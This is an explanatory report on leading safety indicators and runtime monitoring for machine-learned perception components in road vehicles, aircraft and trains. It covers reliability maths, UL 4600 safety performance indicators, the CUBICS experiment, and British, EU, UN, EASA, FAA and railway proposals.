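# Leading Safety Indicators for AI Components in Aircraft, Road Vehicles and Trains

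## What safety indicators are and how they differ from reliability metrics

A leading safety indicator is a measurement that should change when a system becomes less safe, before anyone is harmed. Airlines and railways have long counted near misses for this purpose. Cars, aircraft and trains increasingly contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Engineers want the same kind of early warning for these components.

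In a car, the usual example is a pedestrian detector, a neural network that takes a camera image and outputs a box around each person in it. For aviation, *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) uses the example of an emergency braking system whose network detects "No Entry" signs at an airport, so that the system can alert a crew taxiing towards a restricted area. On a driverless train, a comparable component would detect people and obstacles on the track ahead.

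None of these components is safe or unsafe by itself. If a detector misses a pedestrian, the consequences depend on the car's speed, its brakes, its other sensors and whether the detector finds the person a tenth of a second later. In *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, the report of a seminar of safety engineers and researchers, Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues (2024) call a "safety metric" for machine learning a contradiction, because safety is a property of the system. They prefer to speak of the component's performance.

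The safety case for a whole system is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a stated context. That context includes the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the weather, light, type of road or track and other conditions engineers designed the system for. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that in older systems a human operator keeps the operation within its limits, as a pilot does by avoiding extreme weather. A driverless vehicle has to detect on its own that it is leaving those limits.

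To measure how often a component is right within the ODD, engineers need the ground truth, which is the correct answer for each output. In a test set, people have marked every pedestrian by hand, but nobody has done this for the pedestrians a vehicle meets on the road. Engineers therefore add runtime monitors, which check a component's inputs, outputs or internal signals while it operates, without access to the correct answer. Some monitors cover far more than one component. The robotaxi company Zoox, for example, has a "robot monitor" for the overall health of the vehicle, including both hardware and software, according to *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026).

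### Leading and lagging indicators

A metric becomes an indicator when someone attaches a threshold to it and states the exposure, which is the amount of operation over which to count. The *Safety Management Manual* (2018) of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air transport, illustrates this with runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the runway. A hypothetical organisation starts from 100 excursions per million movements in 2018 and aims to halve that rate by 2022. The manual sets the alarm level at the mean of the preceding period plus one or two standard deviations. A history with large swings therefore produces a higher threshold, which reduces the number of alarms but makes a small deterioration harder to detect.

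The number of runway excursions is a lagging indicator because it counts failures that have already occurred. A leading indicator is meant to change before such failures happen. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) gives the number of low-confidence classifications and the number of violations that a perception monitor reports as examples of leading indicators, and incident rates as an example of a lagging one.

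Whether an indicator is leading or lagging depends on which level of the system it is used to assess. A missed pedestrian is a failure of the detector, so a count of misses is a lagging indicator for the detector. Most misses do not end in a collision, so the same count can be a leading indicator for the whole car. Troubitsyna and colleagues report that their seminar asked what separates leading from lagging metrics at the component and system levels, and found no consolidated view on metrics for the system as a whole.

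A safety performance indicator (SPI), a term introduced by the autonomous-vehicle standard UL 4600, is a metric with a threshold that together test a particular claim in the safety case. For example, the safety case for the sign detector might claim that the camera rarely delivers out-of-distribution inputs, meaning images unlike those in the training data. An SPI could count such images per thousand taxi operations, and a count above the threshold would put the claim in doubt even if the aircraft had never missed a sign. Aviation uses the same abbreviation more loosely, for any indicator that an organisation tracks against its safety objectives.

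An alarm's usefulness depends on its sensitivity, precision and lead time. Sensitivity is the share of failures that are preceded by an alarm, and precision is the share of alarms that are followed by a failure. If a fleet has 10 failures in a year and a monitor raises 200 alarms, 8 of which each precede a different failure, the sensitivity is 80% and the precision is 4%. Lowering the alarm threshold usually raises sensitivity but lowers precision, and operators who receive 192 false alarms a year may well stop responding to the eight correct ones.

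Lead time is the interval between the alarm and the failure, and how much is enough depends on who has to act. An aircraft taxiing at 30 knots, the maximum in Pai's example, covers about 46 metres during the 3 seconds allowed for the pilot to react and another 20 while braking. An alert less than 66 metres before the restricted area comes too late. An indicator for a whole fleet has to give engineers the weeks or months they need to find the cause, correct it and test the correction.

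### What reliability metrics measure

Reliability engineering assumes that a part does its job until it fails. The basic measure is the failure rate λ, the number of failures per hour of operation. If λ is constant, the probability that the part still works after t hours is e^(−λt), and the mean time between failures is 1/λ. A power supply that fails once in 100,000 hours on average has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during a ten-hour shift.

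Since many failures do no harm, safety engineers also use the probability of dangerous failure per hour. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, sets limits on this probability for four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function in continuous use, SIL 1 requires a probability below 10⁻⁵ per hour and SIL 4 a probability below 10⁻⁸. The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 bases its own integrity levels on the severity of the possible harm, the exposure to the situation and how well a driver could control it. Koopman and Widen note that controllability is an awkward criterion for a car without a driver.

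Reliability metrics cover only part of what can go wrong. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reduces IEC 61508 to two principles: an engineering process that finds and removes design errors, and a probabilistic analysis of failures. The process addresses systematic failures, such as a programming mistake that recurs under the same conditions, and the analysis addresses random ones, such as a burnt-out capacitor. If the process is good enough, engineers may leave systematic failures out of the calculation. Civil aviation makes a similar distinction. Pai explains that numerical safety targets have applied only to hardware, while software is assigned a development assurance level that sets how rigorous its development must be.

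A failure rate is informative if the part's function is specified, its failures can be recognised, and the rate stays roughly constant under known conditions. This is mostly true of hardware, so engineers can use failure rates for calculations that no collection of warning signs allows. They can predict how many spare parts a railway will need. They can also calculate how much redundancy reduces the chance of failure. For example, if two independent power supplies each have a 10⁻⁴ chance of failing during a journey, the chance that both fail is 10⁻⁸. Engineers can also set a target for the whole system and derive a target for each part from it.

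Pai carries that last step through to a neural network. Aviation guidance treats a malfunction of the sign alert as minor and accepts a probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour. A fault tree, a diagram that traces a system failure back to combinations of component failures, then leaves the learned component a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation for missing a sign. The network receives 12 images of each sign, and the software behind it confirms the sign if the network has detected it in at least 6. What remains is to find how many single images the network may miss. The component fails when there are 7 or more misses among the 12, so with a miss probability p per image and independent misses,

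P(sign missed) = Σ (12 choose i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)^(12−i), summed from i = 7 to i = 12.

At p = 0.1 this comes to about 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is within the limit, and p could rise to about 0.124 before exceeding it. Pai therefore requires a recall of at least 0.9, meaning that the detector must find at least 90% of real signs (or pedestrians). The derivation also shows that the test set needs 26,393 independent samples to keep the measured error close enough to the true one. Figures like these give a machine-learning team specific targets, when it would otherwise hear only that its detector should be "as good as possible".

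### Why the assumptions weaken

Engineers train pedestrian detectors because nobody can completely describe what a pedestrian looks like. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) argues that if engineers cannot clearly state the preconditions, inputs and outputs, they cannot derive a comprehensive set of tests, and the output can be wrong even if the development process was flawless.

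ISO 26262 does not easily cover this problem. It defines a hazard as coming from malfunctioning behaviour, meaning a failure or unintended behaviour measured against the design intent, and a detector that has learnt a slightly wrong rule is arguably not malfunctioning. A companion standard, ISO 21448, addresses such cases through the concept of functional insufficiency, which is either a gap in the specification or a technical limitation that some triggering condition exposes. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that drove into the rear half of a long articulated bus it was following, because its tracking system followed the front half and did not use its detections of the rear half. No part had broken, so a component failure rate would not include this crash.

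Failures of AI components are also harder to recognise. A dead camera stops producing a picture, but a detector that overlooks a person gives the same output as it would for an empty street, with no box drawn. Even when the ground truth is known, whether one missed image counts as a failure depends on the definition, since the sign detector can miss 6 images of 12 and the driver will still get the alert. Troubitsyna and colleagues trace the problem to a more basic cause, the lack of a fault model. Engineers have tested theories of how conventional hardware and software fail, which they use to decide what to control and where to look, but they have no comparable theory for trained networks.

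The constant rate is where learned components differ most from hardware, though not because they are erratic. A network that stops learning after its release gives the same answer to the same input every time, and it does not wear out. Pai defines its probability of failure as

P(failure) = Σ 1_f(x) · P(x),

where the sum runs over all possible inputs x, P(x) is the probability of meeting that input, and 1_f(x) equals 1 if the network gets it wrong and 0 otherwise. Training fixes the 1s and 0s. All the chance is in P(x), in what the vehicle happens to meet. Move a fleet from a desert city to a foggy coast and its failure rate changes overnight, with not one parameter of the network altered.

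The same fact affects the runway sign calculation, which treats the 12 misses as independent. The aircraft takes all 12 images of the same sign within a second or two, in the same light. A network could detect the sign in all 12 images on nine approaches out of ten and in none on the tenth, when the sun is low. Its recall would be exactly 0.9, as required, but it would miss one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit. Pai knows that successive images are not independent, uses the assumption only to derive the requirements, and insists that engineers verify them on realistic, correlated data. That verification matters because a recall of 0.9 on a set of separate photographs does not show that the system meets its target.

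Redundancy has the same problem. Two networks trained on similar images may well fail to detect the same person in the same fog, and multiplying their failure probabilities then gives far too low an estimate of the chance that both fail. Morikawa and Matsubara propose three or more redundant components that differ either in their kinds of input or in their models, training data and development teams. Troubitsyna and colleagues warn against claiming diversity without proof that the components are sufficiently dissimilar, and consider the value of combining several weak networks an open research question.

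Some engineers would still keep learned components inside the old framework. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) proposes to treat such a component as a mathematical model with probabilistic behaviour and to give it part of the budget for random failures. *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (2020) conjectures that an analogy with hardware may help, since hardware too has different failure probabilities at different temperatures. The analogy has some merit, because engineers still use failure rates for electronics even though chips fail sooner in the heat. But temperature is a single measurable quantity, and engineers know roughly how it affects a chip. For a pedestrian detector, the relevant conditions may include fog, glare, dark clothing and others that no one has listed. The component's share of the budget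 must also be supported by evidence, and *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* puts the evidence needed for SIL 4 at 300 million hours without a failure.

### How a learned component gets worse

If the network stays the same, any deterioration has to come from changes in its surroundings or from people who change something. The world may move away from the training data when, for example, a new kind of scooter appears, a city repaints its crossings, or winter comes. Pai therefore treats a failure probability as valid only while the mix of inputs stays stable.

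The calculation for the runway sign also assumes that the camera is working, calibrated, firmly mounted and transmitting the scene accurately. Dirt on the lens, a loosening bracket or an ageing image sensor gradually makes that assumption false, while the network continues to produce bounding boxes from the degraded image.

Software updates cause abrupt changes. Morikawa and Matsubara conclude that engineers must revalidate the whole system after each retraining, because they cannot trace its effect through the network in any detail. An update also makes the earlier operating record less useful as evidence. Troubitsyna and colleagues discuss companies that extrapolate from the number of miles driven without a crash, a method that assumes the software version stays the same throughout.

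Changes in adjoining components are easy to miss because all the network's metrics can stay the same. Suppose someone tries to reduce false alerts from the runway-sign system by raising the confirmation threshold from 6 detections in 12 images to 8. If recall stays at 0.9 and misses are still independent, the chance of missing a sign rises from 5 in 100,000 to more than 4 in 1,000, well over the limit. This increase would show up in an indicator based on confirmed signs, but not in one based on the network's recall.

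The way people operate a system can also drift. The *Safety Management Manual* adopts Scott Snook's theory of practical drift, which holds that the daily running of any system gradually departs from even a careful design. Technology does not work as predicted, components are added, or procedures prove unworkable, and staff work around these problems in ways that may also bypass a safety control. For example, a crew that ignores sign alerts after hearing many false ones has removed a safeguard without changing any equipment. As long as no accident happens, the loss of safety margin goes unnoticed. According to the manual, audits, observation and indicators can expose the drift, and intervening is easiest when the organisation finds it soon after operation begins.

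### A detector that looks adequate on average

A single reliability figure can hide a lot, as an experiment from August 2026 shows. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, trained the object detector YOLOv12 on BDD100K, a set of 100,000 annotated driving images, and tested it on a separate set of 10,000. The test images contained 24,650 people, and the detector found 16,101 of them, a recall of 0.653. This recall is for single images and includes distant and half-hidden people. A car that films the same person for several seconds gets many more chances to detect them. Herd and colleagues then sorted the people by weather and time of day.

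| Situation | People | Detected | Recall | CUBICS estimate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 24,650 | 16,101 | 0.653 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 0.650 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 0.581 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 0.227 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

In fog at dawn or dusk, the detector found 5 of 22 people. The sample is tiny, but chance probably doesn't explain the gap between this result and the average. If the 22 cases were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 8% to 45%, still well below the average. Some of the 22 may appear in the same photograph, which would widen the interval. Herd and colleagues group this situation with those in which recall looks adequate and the only problem is too little data, which is strange for a recall of 0.25. Their advice to restrict operation in such fog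 or collect more data there is sensible either way.

Overall recall would not reveal the problem even if fog became common. People in fog at dawn or dusk make up fewer than one in a thousand test cases. If their share rose to 5%, overall recall would fall only from 0.653 to 0.632, and an engineer monitoring it could easily mistake the drop for noise.

CUBICS is a framework that tracks a component's successes and failures separately for each combination of conditions. It is intended mainly for components in shadow mode, which run on live data without controlling the vehicle. To estimate the success rate, the software adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the recorded counts. For fog at dawn or dusk, with 5 successes in 22 observations, the estimate is (5 + 1) / (22 + 2) = 0.25. The uncertainty is 2 divided by the same total, so it shrinks as observations accumulate. The test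 set held only one example of a truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. The raw recall is therefore zero, while CUBICS gives 0.33 with an uncertainty of 0.67, which fairly reflects how little a single example shows.

The vehicle's situation often cannot be determined with certainty, in which case CUBICS splits each observation among the possible situations. If the probability of fog is 0.8 and of clear weather 0.2, one missed pedestrian adds 0.8 to the failure count for fog and 0.2 to the count for clear weather. CUBICS then calculates a figure for the whole component by weighting each situation's result by how often that situation occurs. For pedestrians, this gives the same recall as pooling the data, 0.653, but with 21 times the uncertainty, because the calculation now accounts for how few observations some situations have.

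In a simulation of 5,000 operating cycles with eight combinations of rain, wind and daylight, the estimates converged on the failure rates that Herd and colleagues had built in. That confirms the arithmetic under favourable conditions, in which the true situation was always available to the software and the failure rates never changed. Real operation is harder, partly because each update requires knowing whether the output was a hit or a miss. Annotators had supplied this for BDD100K, but a car in shadow mode has to get the ground truth from another source, perhaps a better sensor or people who review recordings.

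Herd and colleagues moved up to half of the clear-day evidence into the accounts for snowy nights and foggy dawns, and concluded that misjudging conditions mainly blurs the differences between situations and does not create false confidence. But under the update rule, it can create false confidence when an account holds few cases. If a weather classifier mislabels the conditions for 1% of clear-day pedestrians as fog at dawn or dusk, about 42 easier cases join the 22 hard ones. The estimate for fog then wrongly doubles from 0.25 to about 0.51, while its stated uncertainty falls from 0.083 to 0.03.

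Dividing the evidence more finely would soon leave too little for each situation. Ten conditions with three values each make 59,049 situations, more than there were people in the test set, so most accounts would contain little besides the two imaginary observations. Yet the division in the experiment was too coarse to separate, for example, people in dark clothing at night, where failures may cluster. The count also treats a miss that could kill the same as one that could not. Missing a person at the far end of the street, mostly hidden behind a parked van, counts as much as missing one in full view just ahead of the car. Herd and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest weighting misses by severity, which would need still more data.

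A more basic weakness of the framework as an early warning is that it never discounts old evidence. If dirt on the lens cut recall in clear daylight from 0.65 to 0.40 overnight, the estimate would still be 0.62 after 500 more pedestrians, 300 of them missed. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* instead uses indicators calculated over a window of operation. A short window would show the drop much sooner, but it would contain fewer observations, and perhaps none in a rare situation such as fog at dawn.

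## The indicators that standards and regulators propose for road, air and rail

A vehicle in service can rarely supply the ground truth that CUBICS needs. Standards bodies, regulators and research projects therefore mostly propose indicators that count events a vehicle can record about itself, such as hard braking or a handover to a human driver. These events are much easier to collect, but they measure the learned component less directly. When the count goes up, engineers still have to find out whether the detector, the brakes or the traffic is responsible.

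The table sorts the main proposals by what they measure. The third column shows whether live operation supplies the ground truth or someone would have to review the recordings to establish it.

| What is measured | Indicator | Does live operation supply the ground truth? | Proposed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Data unlike the training data | No. A monitor gives a score, and a person has to decide whether the input was really new. | Road, air |
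| Inputs | Time outside the ODD or close to its limits | Partly. Sensors can measure speed, place and rainfall, but not a condition that nobody listed. | Road, air |
| Component | Missed or wrong detections | No, unless a later view or another sensor reveals the error. | Road |
| Component | Disagreement between sensors | Partly. At least one sensor is wrong, but it may be unclear which. | Road |
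| Component | Low-confidence or flickering classifications | No. Software can count them, but many will be correct. | Road, air |
| System | Disengagements and other fallback activations | Yes for the event, no for whether it was necessary. | Road |
| System | Share of disengagements that end in a safe stop | Mostly. | Road |
| System | Requests for remote assistance | Yes for the request, but a vehicle unaware of its difficulty sends none. | Road |
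| Behaviour | Safety-distance violations and short times to collision | Only for road users that the vehicle detected. | Road |
| Behaviour | Hard braking, hard cornering and jerk | Yes. | Road |
| Behaviour | Traffic offences | Partly. A vehicle that misreads a sign does not register the offence. | Road |
| Organisation | Overdue fixes and other signs of weak safety management | Yes, from the company's own records. | Road, air, rail |

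Missed detections are the most important errors for a pedestrian detector and the hardest to count. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* discusses the case of a person on a pedestrian crossing. Safety engineers would like to monitor the probability that the car misses the person, but nobody can measure this directly while driving, so the perception software experts have to offer a substitute. One option is to run several networks on the same image (an ensemble) and use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Another is to switch off random parts of a single network over repeated runs (dropout) and measure how much its output varies. Both have the same weakness as redundant networks, because all the networks or runs may miss the same person.

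Comparing different kinds of sensor gives a more reliable substitute. Suppose a car has a camera, a radar and a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and its software accepts whatever at least two of them agree on. The software can count how often each sensor disagrees with the other two, even if the car always drives safely. A camera that used to disagree once in 10,000 comparisons and now disagrees once in 500 has probably got worse. The method fails when two sensors make the same mistake, because the software then records the correct one as faulty.

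Some behaviour indicators are less objective than they look because they depend on the component that engineers want to check. A car calculates its distance to a pedestrian from its own detections, so if it drives within half a metre of someone it never detected, it records no violation. The recorded count of close passes could therefore fall as the detector gets worse, unless an independent sensor or a complaint from the pedestrian reveals the ones it missed.

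### What UL 4600 requires

UL 4600 is a voluntary standard for autonomous products from the American standards organisation UL. It leaves the numerical thresholds to the developer but sets strict rules for how to use them. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger et al., 2024) traces safety performance indicators (SPIs) through the whole standard, whose provisions range from mandatory to recommended. A developer who wants to conform must build SPIs into the safety case.

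A breached threshold means that the claim is false, but staying within the threshold does not show that the claim is true. For example, an SPI for the claim that a car detects pedestrians early enough to stop might count emergency braking close to a pedestrian. A month without such braking may mean that detection is good, or that the detector missed several people who did not step into the road.

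Under the standard, many SPIs test an assumption in the safety case rather than measure danger directly. If the safety case assumes that a fallback works 99% of the time but it works only 90% of the time in the fleet, it fails ten times as often as assumed, and the safety argument is wrong even if nobody has been hurt. Similarly, if a backup computer takes over every ten minutes when the designers expected it to do so once a year, passengers notice nothing, but the chance that both computers fail together is far higher than planned.

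UL 4600 does not accept reliance on lagging indicators alone. Collisions and injuries reveal a false safety claim only after harm has occurred, so the standard also calls for indicators that predict mishaps, such as unexpected activations of a fail-safe. Ratiu and colleagues add that the warning must come early enough for the company to react.

A developer can easily pick a leading indicator that predicts nothing. The standard therefore "highly recommends" that developers use leading metrics to estimate the remaining risk, compare those estimates with the lagging results, and keep recalibrating. If a company expects one collision for every 5,000 episodes of hard braking, it should see about 10 collisions in 50,000 episodes. If it sees 30, each episode indicates three times as much risk as the company thought, and the company should lower its threshold for hard braking. The advice is sound,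 but it only works when there are enough collisions to compare with the estimate. A company that expected two collisions and had one has learnt almost nothing about how many episodes of hard braking correspond to a collision.

Software updates limit how much data is available for each safety performance indicator (SPI). UL 4600 requires developers to link SPI data to the configuration that produced them, and to consider changing the SPIs when they assess the safety impact of an update. A company that updates its software every month can therefore use only a month of data for each version, unless it can argue that the update did not affect the relevant safety claim.

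When an indicator breaches its threshold, the developer has to look for the root cause and then respond. According to Ratiu and colleagues, the response can range from lowering speeds or shortening maintenance intervals to closing off certain areas or, in an extreme case, grounding the fleet. Engineers can also correct the software or add training data. How quickly they must act depends on the increase in risk and the size of the fleet. A fault that would take a year to cause a crash in a fleet of 100 cars might take four days in a fleet of 10,000.

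Ratiu and colleagues, several of whom work for Volkswagen companies, then acknowledge that nobody can guarantee in advance that the leading indicators chosen under their scheme will predict losses, or do so early enough to act. Restricting the fleet may not be enough either. They therefore propose a further layer of indicators, called meta-SPIs, that measure how well the others perform.

### Proposals for Britain and for American truck fleets

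Under UL 4600, developers judge their own products. A regulator that wants to compare companies needs common measures. The most detailed attempt to choose them is *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (Perren, Reed and colleagues, 2022), in which the British transport consultancy TRL advised the Department for Transport on what a future "in-use regulator" should collect from automated vehicles.

Counting deaths would take far too long to show whether low-speed automated vehicles are safe. Urban roads in Britain have 4.84 deaths per billion vehicle miles. To show with 95% confidence that the automated vehicles' death rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive about 612 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred vehicles almost 35 years of driving day and night at 20 mph. A much more dangerous fleet would be detected sooner, so Perren and colleagues still want the regulator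 to track collisions, passenger injuries and other harm such as fires.

They considered 15 leading indicators that could give earlier warning, in five groups: how the vehicle moves, how close it gets to others, its internal health, how appropriately it behaves, and how safe people feel. They rated each indicator high, medium or low on eight criteria, including data availability, the expected link to harm, coverage of different collision types, and whether comparable data exist for human drivers. The last criterion matters because the Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland had recommended human driving as the benchmark. Hard braking and close passes also occur with human drivers, but disengagements have no human equivalent to compare against.

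Perren and colleagues then drew up two lists, one for a future with all the necessary data and one for immediate use. The immediate list keeps four groups:

- proximity to other road users, such as the time to collision
- disengagements, together with whether the vehicle reached a safe stop
- speed, acceleration and jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes
- traffic offences

Correct detection of objects appears only on the ideal list. Perren and colleagues regard perception failures as closely related to collisions but difficult to measure, because they are "unknown occurrences". At first, the regulator would therefore have to do without the indicator closest to the learned component.

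They acknowledge that nobody had established how well the other indicators predict harm in automated vehicles. They base their expectations largely on human drivers, and the comparison may not hold. A person who brakes hard has often been inattentive, but an automated car may brake hard because it mistook a plastic bag for a child. It may also fail to recognise a child and drive past smoothly.

One proposed test of an indicator in use is to review what happened each time it triggered. In the example given, 10% of triggers are collisions, 60% are clearly risky situations such as near-collisions, and 30% are false positives. By the proposal's calculation, this indicator is seven times as useful as recording collisions alone. An indicator with 10% collisions and 90% false positives adds nothing. But the difference between the two depends entirely on the reviewers' opinion that the 60% were dangerous,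 which does not show that a fleet with more such situations will have more collisions. The calculation also leaves out collisions that occurred without a trigger, so it measures the indicator's precision but not its sensitivity.

A vehicle can record how often it came too close to other road users, or the share of its travel time that it spent too close. A single long episode of tailgating adds only one to the count but can greatly increase the share of time, so Perren and colleagues recommend calculating both. They also recommend separating the data by factors that affect risk, such as the type of road user involved.

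If manufacturers set their own thresholds, they can fit them closely to their vehicles and ODDs, but the regulator cannot compare companies. Common thresholds would allow comparison, but a small difference between two ODDs may change the risk a great deal. Perren and colleagues suggest that manufacturers could set the thresholds at first, and that common ones could follow once the data show how conditions affect risk.

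Under their scheme, operators collect the data and manufacturers calculate the indicators, usually over 6 to 12 months. The regulator compares the results with human driving and with the vehicle's past performance. Only the manufacturer concerned sees its comparison, while the public gets figures for the scheme as a whole. The long reporting period is suitable for tracking trends, but a detector that deteriorates in January might not show up in the aggregate until the summer. Noticing the problem sooner would depend largely on the separate duty to investigate individual events as they occur.

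Parliament has since passed the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which requires the government to monitor the general performance of authorised vehicles and report on it every year. The act also lets regulators demand information, impose fines and suspend an authorisation. It does not make TRL's list law. In 2025 the government said it aimed to fully implement the act in the second half of 2027.

American truck fleets have similar guidance, though with less official weight. Virginia Tech produced the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration's *Trucking Fleet Concept of Operations for Automated Driving System-equipped Commercial Motor Vehicles* with a federal grant that the agency managed from 2020 to 2024. It includes advice on safety metrics but does not require fleets to collect them. A haulage company also has less access to data than a developer. Its own telematics can show hard braking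 and sudden lane changes, but the company sees the perception system's confidence scores only if the supplier shares them.

### In-service monitoring under European and UN rules

Commission Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 governs the type approval of fully automated road vehicles in the European Union. It requires manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in service and report safety-relevant occurrences to the approval authority. These include operation outside the ODD and failures to reach a safe stop when one was necessary, both of which can happen without a collision. The regulation therefore makes some leading information compulsory, but it sets no limit on the number of such events per million kilometres.

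The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle rules apply well beyond Europe, has been developing a broader assessment method. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) describes its five pillars: simulation, track tests, public-road tests, an audit of the manufacturer's procedures, and in-service monitoring and reporting. The UNECE working party specifies what an assessment should contain but supplies no tools to carry it out. European research projects had concentrated on the first three pillars. The CERTAIN project, which runs from 2025 to 2028, is meant to work out the in-service part.

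CERTAIN is meant to detect when a vehicle in daily traffic responds differently from the one that passed the assessment. This is more practical to check than whether the vehicle is safe, because engineers can compare the vehicle with its own test results. The comparison would be a good way to catch a faulty update, but it would miss a weakness that was already present in testing, such as poor recall in fog that no test scenario covered.

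Existing rules already set a few thresholds that indicators can use. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, specifies a minimum following distance, for example, and an indicator can count how often a vehicle falls below it. Other requirements in the regulation are much harder to measure, such as that the system shall not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", and that it should aim for stable motion within the lane. For these, somebody has to decide what a competent driver would have done. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe a method in which expert assessors ride with human drivers and record their opinion of the driving, and researchers then look for the range of distances that the assessors accept. So far the method has a proof of concept for following another car on a motorway. Extending it to every scenario and every European driving culture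 would take a lot of work.

According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the EU's AI Act applies in full to high-risk AI in products such as toys and medical devices, but only to a limited extent in motor vehicles, civil aviation and rail, where it relies on each sector's own legislation to adopt its requirements. A carmaker therefore has to consult type-approval law, and an aircraft manufacturer the aviation regulator, to find out what it must monitor.

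### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) regulates aviation safety in Europe, and its rules on AI are still proposals. It published the first in November 2025. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that this proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work with them. EASA presents it as a set of detailed specifications that responds to the AI Act. The consultation closed in March 2026. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not published its responses to the comments by 10 September, and that a second proposal would apply the general framework to individual parts of aviation.

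According to an EASA statement in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the proposal limits how critical an AI system may be at first, and it bars safety-related systems from learning in service. The ban on learning makes monitoring easier, because the network itself cannot cause an indicator to change between releases.

Until the rules are final, applicants work with an EASA concept paper. In Issue 02, from March 2024, EASA states that the paper is not yet definitive guidance. However, EASA has applied its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which bind the applicant in that project, so otherwise voluntary objectives can be compulsory for that applicant.

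The concept paper covers the component in more detail than the road rules do. It asks applicants to design systems that check whether inputs stay within the ODD, in both range and distribution, and whether outputs stay within set limits of performance and confidence. For continuous safety assessment, the applicant should decide which data to record, set target values, thresholds and evaluation periods, look for trends that reduce the safety margin, and correct the problems found. The applicant proposes the numerical values.

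Pai's runway-sign detector, which needs 6 detections in 12 images to confirm a sign, can illustrate what such numbers might look like. At the required recall of 0.9, and if misses are independent, about 2.6% of signs are confirmed narrowly, with only 6 to 8 detections. If recall falls to 0.8, that share rises to about 20%, while the share of signs missed altogether is only 0.4%. Over an evaluation period of 200 signs, an airline would expect 5 narrow confirmations at a recall of 0.9 and 40 at 0.8, but fewer than one missed sign in either case. An alarm at 10 narrow confirmations, about two standard deviations above the number expected at the required recall, would reveal the decline long before a count of missed signs could.

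This indicator needs no ground truth beyond the confirmed signs, but it can reveal a problem only if the software still detects the sign in some images. If low sun hides a sign in all 12 images, the software records neither a narrow confirmation nor a miss. An airline would have to compare the detections with an airport map to discover that the software had missed a sign.

In June 2026, EASA opened a ten-week consultation on Issue 03 of the concept paper, which extends its guidance to reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and "advanced automation", where the human may be remote or absent. EASA also lists performance monitoring as part of AI assurance in a 2026 paper for a regional meeting of the International Civil Aviation Organization. Monitoring will have to catch more failures in these more autonomous systems, since no pilot is there to notice that the sign alert has stopped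 working.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has taken a less detailed approach. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which continues to change in use. It sets out principles for assuring the safety of both but prescribes no indicators. The binding rules are older and more general. Airlines must run a safety management system that monitors safety performance, and a 2024 amendment extends this duty to charter operators and certain manufacturers. Holders of design approvals must also report certain failures, malfunctions and defects. An airline could use these systems and flight data monitoring to track a learned component, but the duty to monitor safety performance does not specify measuring out-of-distribution inputs or confidence scores.

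### Rail

Driverless metros have run for decades without learned components, because fences and platform doors keep people off the track. An open railway line has level crossings, trespassers and fallen trees, so a driverless train there needs to detect obstacles much as a car does. The German research project safe.trAIn, led by Siemens, examined how to prove the safety of AI for driverless regional trains.

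*Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance of ML-based Systems in the Railway Domain* (Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues, 2023), written by members of the project, outlines a cycle in which feedback from operation leads to retraining and a new release, with safety assurance built into the same workflow. The paper offers a process for using indicators more than a list of them. The process would require railways to approve software changes much faster than they are used to, since an early warning is of limited value if the corrected detector then waits a year for approval.

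In *Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control*, Peleska, Haxthausen and Lecomte (2022) tried to apply UL 4600 to railways. They designed a hypothetical autonomous train controller, evaluated it against the standard, and concluded that freight trains and metros with this design could be certified on that basis. The result is encouraging for the general form of the safety case, but it provides little evidence about the SPIs, because a hypothetical train has no operating record to test them against.

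The road indicators would need considerable adaptation for trains. A train passing a platform comes within a couple of metres of everyone near the edge, so a car's safety distance would produce a violation at every station. Time to collision is also less useful because a train cannot steer and needs a long way to stop. At 160 km/h and a steady deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, braking alone takes almost a kilometre. The distance at which a detector first reports an object would probably be a better indicator. Engineers could measure it in service by using the mapped positions of signals, bridges and level crossings to calculate how far away each one was when the detector picked it up.

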